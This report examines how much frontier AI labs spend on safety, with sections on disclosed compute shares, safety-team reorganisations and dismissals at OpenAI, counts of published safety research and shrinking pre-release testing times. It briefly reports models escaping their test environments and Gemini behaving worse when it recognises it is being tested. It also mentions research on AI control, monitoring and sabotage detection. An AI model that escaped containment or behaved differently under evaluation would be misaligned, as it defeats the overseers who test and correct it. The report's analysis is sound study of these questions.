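OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale but has postponed it until at least 2027, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta publish audited accounts every year, but each reports research and development as one total, covering everything from advertising software to AI models. American accounting rules do not require a separate figure for AI safety.

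In 2023 Meta announced that it had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016. Most of this work dealt with abusive posts, fake accounts and election interference on Facebook and Instagram. The figures contain little information about how Meta tests or controls its AI models, though counting them as AI safety would put Meta far ahead of every other frontier lab.

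The disclosed shares consist of a broken promise and an overhead figure from OpenAI, and one week of data from Anthropic. Each uses a different total. They cannot show whether one company does more than another, or whether any company's share of research compute has risen or fallen since 2023.

### What else the chips could do

The accounts do show that the incentive to economise on safety compute has grown. Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in an average of $1.14 in revenue in the first half of 2025, and $6.84 a year later. The next dollar might earn less than the average, but using a chip for a safety experiment now probably costs the company several times as much in lost sales as it did in 2025. Cash is less of a constraint. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion.

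A lab could get extra compute for safety research by taking it from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a lab divides its compute among these three uses. Only taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, the lab should take compute only from customers if they stand to gain enough from the final, most capable systems, and otherwise from capability research as well.

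In Gan's main scenario, moving customers' compute to safety early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. Like those in Gan's model of the race between labs, the starting probabilities are assumptions, as are many other parts of the analysis.

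The result matters because the argument for a race to the bottom usually assumes that safety work slows a lab down. A lab that took resources for safety from sales could raise its safety share without falling behind technically, though it would lose revenue. Gan treats the supply of compute as already committed, but a real company that earns less this year may be able to buy fewer chips later, which would slow it somewhat.

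### Why estimates of safety budgets disagree

Because so little has been disclosed, people have turned to other figures. The web page *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts Anthropic's spending on safety and alignment at 5 to 8 per cent of its costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, and that of its competitors at 1 to 3 per cent. The estimate for Anthropic is close to the company's own figure of 6 per cent, but the company's figure was a share of research compute, not of all costs. Together, the estimated percentages and dollar amounts imply total costs of $8 billion to $9 billion. That matches neither 2025, when Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion, nor 2024, when they were about $3.4 billion, judging by its revenue and operating loss.

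The page also lists safety separately from compute and staff, although safety spending goes largely to compute and staff. An interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of models, could be counted under either staff or safety. The estimate could be roughly right, but no one can tell without a published company budget. The same is true of most figures that circulate online, which tend to be based on other estimates.

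Two honest accountants with full access to a company's books could still reach different totals for its safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions and admit mistakes makes it both safer and easier to sell. Protecting a model from thieves prevents misuse and also protects the company's property. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If the 5,000-person company in the first example did the same and counted those engineers as safety staff, its safety share would rise from 4 per cent to 7 per cent, then drop back when they returned. By early summer most of Anthropic's teams had met the conditions for returning, so a July count would have missed most of the effort.

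Some costs of safety are lost income, which doesn't appear in a safety budget. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and the company expects the proportion to shrink as it enforces the rules better. Mint notes that the offenders probably include rival labs using Claude's answers to train their own models, so not all of the lost income would be a cost of safety.

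News reports also label the same figures differently. The safety work in Anthropic's 6 per cent includes alignment research, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same figures as between 6 and 12 per cent of computing resources going to "safety monitoring". A reader who compared that with OpenAI's 20 per cent could wrongly conclude that OpenAI monitors its models two or three times as heavily, when the comparison would be between research at one company and monitoring at the other.

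In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. Their sample disclosure, which uses invented numbers, shows 64 per cent of compute going to capability research, 4 per cent to other research, including safety, and 4 per cent to the classifiers that screen users' requests and models' answers. If all the other research is safety research, safety accounts for 4 per cent of all compute, 8 per cent if the classifiers are included, or 6 per cent of research compute.

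An auditor would still need a rule for work that serves both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research, because they aim to slow AI progress and a company could otherwise relabel its work to escape a limit. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and that their rule will sometimes misclassify harmless work. This rule would also produce lower safety shares than a company is likely to report under its own definition.

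## Safety staff: numbers, departures and reorganisations

It is hard to decide who counts as safety staff. Outsiders rely on company statements, the author lists of research papers, job titles and surveys, and each method misses different people. Employees are still easier to count than chips, because they can be identified by name and job title and some talk to reporters.

A company that announces a safety staff figure chooses its own definition, which is how Meta arrived at 40,000. Author lists are public and hard to fake, but they leave out people who run tests, watch for misuse or write policy, and a company that publishes less will seem to have lost staff. Job titles cover those people but follow no common scheme. The Kommersant report *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* described David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, as the head of its safety department. Two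 months earlier, an OpenAI spokesperson had called Saachi Jain "head of safety".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a survey of the companies it covers, which includes nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded, but the other four companies in the index, including xAI, did not.

The following figures count very different groups.

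| Company | Date | Group counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Staff working on the safety of future, much more capable AI | About 16, down from about 30 |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Mission alignment team | 7 |
| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Product engineers on loan to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 |
| Meta | 2023 | All safety and security staff, mostly for Facebook and Instagram | About 40,000 |
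| xAI | Mid-2026 | Safety team | No evidence of a meaningful one |

Dividing any of these figures by the company's total headcount would give a misleading share of staff working on safety. OpenAI's 16 excludes staff working on the misuse of existing models, and Anthropic's 150 were temporary. OpenAI's two figures also do not show a fall from 16 to 7, because the mission alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, and it is debatable whether that was safety work.

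The entry for xAI comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers recommended that the company "build a substantial safety team". xAI did not answer the survey, so it may have safety staff the reviewers did not know about, although the survey gave it a chance to describe them. A small or missing team would also fit the reviewers' finding that xAI has no procedure connecting dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model.

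### OpenAI's safety teams from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's changes are the best documented. In May 2024, both leaders of its superalignment team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, left within days of each other. Ilya Sutskever, also OpenAI's chief scientist, left first. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote in his farewell post that he was confident the company would make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, both safe and useful. Jan Leike left next. He said that disagreements had reached a breaking point and called for "cultural change", as reported in The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work into its wider research.

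That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left that year, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and was counting former colleagues from outside, but he knew the group well, and his estimate is the only figure in the table for losses from a defined group of safety researchers.

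OpenAI created its mission alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, in September 2024. A month later it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned (CNBC, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that some of the work went to OpenAI's new chief economist and that Brundage did not specify where the rest of the staff would go.

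The mission alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In February the company also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

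The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Wired that safety work needed to be "integrated with frontier-model development", with an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

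In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. As The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out, both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. The Next Web counts Preparedness as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after superalignment and AGI Readiness. Including mission alignment would bring the total to four. If OpenAI is right that it did not disband Preparedness, each count falls by one.

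### What the reorganisations changed

A reorganisation can weaken safety work even if no staff leave. When one executive is responsible for both research and safety, that executive may settle disputes between them privately, and outsiders may never learn that a safety team objected. A separate safety team can also assess all of a model's risks, while specialists in biology or hacking each see only some of them.

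But engineers can ignore a separate team's warnings. A specialist who works in the group that builds the model has a chance to change it early, which is roughly what Chen said OpenAI wanted. The old structure was not fully independent either. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews safety decisions. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, so its recommendation was about the structure before the July changes.

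The evidence since July is inconclusive. In August OpenAI slowed development of a model because of its hacking ability, so it could still act on a warning after the reorganisation. However, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as the company found that those models had escaped their test environments.

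A clearer pattern is that the disbanded teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, worked mainly on AI that did not yet exist, while the specialists who now report to Jain work largely on dangers from models OpenAI has or will soon have. This only partly fits the prediction that rivalry shrinks work on harms to outsiders, since hacking and biological weapons are such harms and OpenAI kept senior people on both. Scandinaro's new job is an exception to the pattern, because he now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself.

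Competition probably had some influence on these choices. The Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core business. Anthropic was growing faster at the time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $24 billion to about $40 billion by August.

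But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and it described the changes as streamlining. Companies often simplify their structure before a share sale, even when they have no close rival. OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, so the cuts were not limited to safety.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual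 property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) sets out their accounts.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

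Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That had not happened by 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four outside organisations beginning work inside the company. The researchers also feared that colleagues will now keep quiet, which is harder to check. If they are right, the dismissals would damage safety work by more than the loss of three people, but headcounts would not show it. Neither side named competition as the reason for the dismissals.

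### Comparing departures with ordinary turnover

People often leave technology companies, so a list of departures means little without a normal turnover rate for comparison. A group of 30 would lose four or five people a year at 15 per cent turnover, and nine at 30 per cent. By Kokotajlo's estimate, OpenAI's group lost about 14, which would be unusual even over a full year.

The 14 departures are not 14 independent judgments of OpenAI's safety practice, because colleagues who work closely together often leave together, especially after their leaders go. OpenAI had also been through an exceptional crisis. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, who soon returned, and the dispute over safety and control continued for months.

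The departures of 2026 are harder to distinguish from general turnover. Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left OpenAI by mid-August, as did Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, after less than a year. But Business Insider had counted 12 executive departures from OpenAI that year, including the head of revenue, who announced her departure eight months into the job. At least seven researchers had gone to Meta the year before. Senior safety staff may still have left at a disproportionate rate, but showing that would require knowing how many senior people worked on safety before the departures.

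Some safety staff left for rival companies. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as did Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Such moves shift safety expertise between companies without changing the industry's total. If more safety researchers join Anthropic than leave it, the companies diverge, even if each departure looks like a sign of decline at the company losing staff.

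Others continued safety work outside the large labs. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. They can no longer object to a risky release from inside OpenAI, but they can criticise the industry more freely.

Anthropic's loan of 150 product engineers shows that a lab can also increase this kind of staff quickly without hiring anyone. Security and privacy work protects the public, but engineers on a temporary assignment are a poor substitute for people who have spent years studying how models deceive users. The loan is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to slow product development for a time than that its safety research grew.

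### The reasons people gave

The reasons reported for the best-known resignations vary, and few of them are directly about rivals.

| Reported reason or complaint | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Racing between companies | Jacob Coxon (Anthropic, September 2026); Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) |
| Products ahead of safety, or company culture | Jan Leike (OpenAI, May 2024); David Robinson (OpenAI, October 2026) |
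| Limits on what he could publish | Miles Brundage (OpenAI, October 2024) |
| A military contract | Alex Turner (Google DeepMind, July 2026) |
| A world in "peril" | Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, February 2026) |
| No criticism of safety | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI, May 2024) |

Leike's complaint could indirectly describe competition, since a company may hurry a product because a rival is about to release its own, but a company with no rivals could also hurry one for revenue. Turner resigned after Google signed a deal with the US Defense Department that he said had no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had earlier gathered support from more than 250 employees for a petition and sent management a 25-page alternative proposal, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). He objected to what Google would allow customers to do with its models, which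 is separate from how much effort it puts into testing them.

Coxon made the most direct link to competition. He wrote that OpenAI, his former employer, and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had little financial reason to exaggerate. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

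Coxon's testimony is nevertheless weak evidence that competition had already lowered safety practice. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Such paranoia could help people justify pushing ahead, which is close to the mechanism of a race to the bottom.

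Coxon's resignation also did not reduce Anthropic's safety staff. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. His departure therefore very slightly raised the share of Anthropic's employees who work on safety.

Some people who shared Coxon's view stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A count of resignations would leave out Hubinger, even though his job gives him a closer view of the company's safety work than Coxon had.

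## Published safety research

Papers are easier to count than safety staff because they have dates and named authors, and their titles indicate what the staff were working on. Bibliometric studies measure a research field by its publications. Bias can enter at each step, as researchers choose which companies and years to cover, collect the papers, separate safety research from other work, count papers and citations (references from later papers), and calculate safety research's share of the total.

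### How the counts are made

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and the main server for preprints (papers posted without waiting for peer review). They kept papers that a company had put on its website or whose first author it employed, if the work could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large accidents or enable large-scale misuse. That left 80 papers. The first version of the study had fewer because an error in the code excluded some.

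In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, and covered January 2020 to March 2025. Their main source, the public index OpenAlex, contained no Anthropic papers, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do this for Meta, so Meta's total is probably too low.

The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 9,439 papers for words such as "safety", "bias" and "trust", then had an OpenAI model check the matches. The model rejected around two-thirds of them, leaving 1,178 safety papers. This method missed any safety paper that used none of the listed words in its title or abstract.

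The definition of safety affects counts of safety research even more. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, defines safety research as any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes this definition as broad by design and the resulting figures as estimates. In ETO's *AI safety*, the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 include the engineering company Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

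The number of safety papers credited to companies also depends on how joint papers are counted. Strauss and colleagues give each institution a fraction of a paper, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis companies produced 37 per cent of the safety papers, compared with 33 per cent if every paper counts as one. The counting method can matter far more for a single company. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study of the three main machine-learning conferences, credits Google DeepMind with 107 safety papers if one author from the company is enough, but 42 if the company must have led the work.

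Citation counts are even more fragile, because a few papers receive most of the citations. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

### Growth in the field and in the labs

Safety research as a whole has grown quickly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with annual output rising by 312 per cent. Safety was still only about 2 per cent of all AI research. The conference study, published in 2026 and the most recent of these counts, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted from 2019 onwards.

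| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of this growth took place outside the frontier labs. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most about a tenth of the safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list, which includes the labs, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The table is therefore good evidence that academic interest in safety grew, but it is a poor guide to what the companies did.

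In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke (2026) classified 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index by title. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may not be real, because a reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work, and listed more than a dozen examples. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more.

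Another reader objected that no lab publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. This affects any measure of safety's share of published research. Suppose a lab writes 100 papers a year on capabilities and 20 on safety. If it publishes them all, safety's share is 17 per cent. If it keeps 80 of the capability papers and 5 of the safety papers secret, the share rises to 43 per cent, although the lab has done the same work and outsiders learn less about safety.

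| Study | Safety papers | Last date covered | Safety share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 | July 2024 | Not calculated |
| ETO | About 45,000 up to 2023 | End of 2024, after an update | About 2% up to 2023 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | March 2025 | Companies 16%, universities 12% |
| Finke | Not stated | 2025 | Shown only as curves |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 | Mid-2026 | 4.2% |

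None of the five sources gives a yearly count of safety papers by company that extends into 2026. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. These are selected examples, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean more research.

ETO's count of safety articles by American authors fell when it updated its data, most likely because it had improved its information on where authors work, as its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes. In the figures for 2018 to 2023, about 13,500 safety articles, or 30 per cent, had American authors. In the update, which covers 2019 to 2024, only 11,829 did, or 21 per cent, although the field was larger in that period.

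### Which subjects grew and which stayed thin

Commercial usefulness explains some of what the labs published, but not all. In the study by Delaney and colleagues, 31 of the 80 papers were about making better use of human feedback in training. Such training began as a safety technique and also makes a chatbot more helpful. Interpretability came second with 19 papers, followed by robustness to unusual inputs with 10 and safety evaluations with 9. One paper covered "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. None covered safety between interacting AI systems, or "control", which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer.

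Robustness to hostile inputs was the largest safety subject at the conferences until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Interpretability has the most papers over the whole period (657). Work on tests for dangerous capabilities (55 papers) and monitoring (53) grew from almost nothing. Papers on control (9) and model organisms (5) are still rare at these conferences.

The conference figures probably understate recent work on control and monitoring inside the labs. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two years of research by Google DeepMind's main team on catastrophic risks from AI. The team prioritized monitoring because it might soon be needed in practice. It published a plan for control and studied when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, because a monitor can then read that reasoning. Anthropic has published work on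 model organisms on its alignment blog. Delaney and colleagues had not expected companies to gain much more reason to study that subject, so this work is slight evidence against a purely commercial explanation.

The number of papers on a topic can also fall for scientific reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers used to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They moved most of their effort elsewhere after finding that the method mostly failed to help with practical tasks. Fewer papers on it would reflect what they learned, but someone counting papers could easily mistake the drop for neglect.

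Harms after release remained the least studied area. Strauss and colleagues found that papers on high-risk uses made up 4 per cent of companies' output and 6 per cent of universities'. Only four papers in their data dealt with moderation and filtering, although chatbots rely on both. The next table compares companies and universities in several subjects, counting all papers, not only those about safety.

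| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 13% |

Companies published relatively more about errors that annoy their customers and less about misinformation, which mostly harms other people. That is roughly what we would expect if customers reward some kinds of safety and not others. But the numbers are small and the search was crude. The medical row, for example, includes only papers whose title or abstract mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. The figures are also five-year totals, so they can't show whether growing competition made the imbalance worse. Strauss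 and colleagues attribute the imbalance to commercial incentives and the labs' long-standing interest in extreme future risks, and the second has little to do with rivals.

### Restrictions on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) cites one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Those papers introduced the design used in ChatGPT and its rivals.

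The motive is unusually clear in this case. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the report as saying that the aim was to stop competitors from benefiting from Google's research. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

An embargo on commercially valuable techniques need not affect safety. More worryingly, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and OpenAI's. Finke adds that safety researchers he knows personally at Google DeepMind have described more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. However, Shah and Farquhar's team published its finding that Gemini can behave worse when it recognises that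 it is being tested. The company has therefore not suppressed all unflattering safety research, though nobody outside knows what proportion it releases.

Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output fell between 2023 and 2024, and the restrictions don't fully explain this. The fall covered all research on generative AI and came before the newspaper's report, though possibly not before the new rules. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no commercial chatbot to protect. Some of the drop may come from gaps in the index, and some from Google DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the maker of Gemini.

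Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs, and that at least two employees had left partly for this reason. OpenAI said it had only widened the economic team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. A company might suppress such findings to protect its reputation even if it had no competitors.

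### When AI systems do the research

Counting papers made some sense as a measure of effort when each one took a team several months, but AI agents are changing that. OpenAI says its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and are writing code faster and running more experiments. Those claims are about research in general. But in Anthropic's figures for July 2026, safety's share of compute was about twice as large in agent-driven research as in research overall, so agents may be doing a disproportionate amount of safety research.

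If AI agents halved the human work behind a paper, a lab could publish as much as before with half the safety researchers. Whether safety work would have declined depends on the quality of the papers, and people still have to check them. Automation could also reduce the number of papers, because engineers can run an automated auditor on one model after another and fix what it finds without anyone writing a paper. Google DeepMind's Gram, for example, looks for sabotage by a model and tries to isolate its cause.

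### Less work or less sharing

A lab that publishes fewer papers may be doing less safety research or telling outsiders less about it. Google DeepMind has at least some safety research that it has not published. Shah and Farquhar write that part of their team there studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. That group spends most of its effort on unpublished experiments with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes. Most of the team's work on safeguards is also unpublished, and its priorities have shifted towards putting methods into Google's products. Over the same two years, the team's members advised more than 70 outside projects, but a count by first author would credit few of them to the company.

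Labs publish other results in places that the studies leave out. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, for example, so a lab that reported a new test in a system card instead of a paper would appear to have done less safety research. Labs also have good reason to leave some results unpublished. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how a model resists attack can teach attackers how to get past its defenses.

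Secrecy can reduce safety across the industry even if no lab does less safety research. Labs have to rediscover each other's methods, and those with small safety teams may never do so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread through the industry partly because its inventors published it. A lab that keeps a better safeguard secret may gain customers, but the safeguard then protects the public only from risks posed by that lab's models.

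Regulators lack full records of how people use AI models and what goes wrong. Only the companies have these records, and Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies have financial and legal reasons to play down what they contain. They propose giving approved researchers and auditors graded access to the data, with some legal protection for companies that take part. Without such access, publishing selectively could do more damage than publishing less overall. If a lab releases its successful safety experiments and withholds the failures, a regulator who reads every paper will overestimate how well the safeguards work.

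## Testing before release

Delaying a research paper by a month does little harm, but a new model's tests have to fit between its training and its launch. If rivals push a lab to save time, testing is an obvious step to shorten.

### Which version the testers see

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and then to external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During this process, testers do several kinds of work, often on different versions of the model. Labs save copies, called checkpoints, during training, and later training or new safeguards can change how the model behaves.

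| Step | What testers try to find out | Version they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Could the model help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network? | Checkpoints from during and after training, sometimes without refusals |
| Red-teaming | Can people, or other models, provoke harmful behaviour? | Successive checkpoints with unfinished safeguards |
| Safeguard tests | Do the refusals and filters withstand attack? | A near-final model, ideally set up exactly as it will launch |
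| External evaluation | Any of the above | Whatever the company supplies |
| Release decision | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The launch model, judged partly on tests of earlier versions |

Testers ask for a version without refusals because a model that refuses to discuss a virus may still contain the information, and a determined user may extract it. METR (2026) had such a version when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of June 2026, along with the final checkpoint and the model's unedited reasoning. A more demanding test is to train a copy of the model on specialised material to see how capable a skilled misuser could make it. This requires custom data and outside experts, which makes it tempting to skip.

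Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the leaders. In 2023 OpenAI also had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability, and OpenAI named GPT-4 as the joint board's first case. Microsoft's veto was a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although Microsoft had its own commercial reasons to want GPT-4 released.

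### How long the tests took

The published figures come from different people and cover different work.

| Release | Reported time | Whose tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Internal and external |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for the tests of catastrophic risk | Internal |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week | External (METR) |
| o3, April 2025 | Days | Internal and external |
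| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks | External (METR) |
| Unnamed models, July 2026 | In some cases days instead of weeks | External |

The contrast between GPT-4 and o3 comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report. Its eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had days for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling this "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources attributed the shorter testing to OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Insiders seldom name competition so directly as the cause of a specific change in safety practice, so this is among the better evidence for a race to the bottom.

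OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed it to the updated Preparedness Framework.

The drop from six months to a few days is probably exaggerated. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, so that figure includes fixing the model as well as testing it. The few days are how long particular testers had for their own part of the work. Still, the longer period was useful. A GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

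Another complaint in the Financial Times report was that OpenAI had promised to train special copies of its models to check for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had done so only with older, weaker models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires this kind of test and that it documents its methods openly. Automation does not answer this complaint, because a quick test of an old model still leaves the new one untested.

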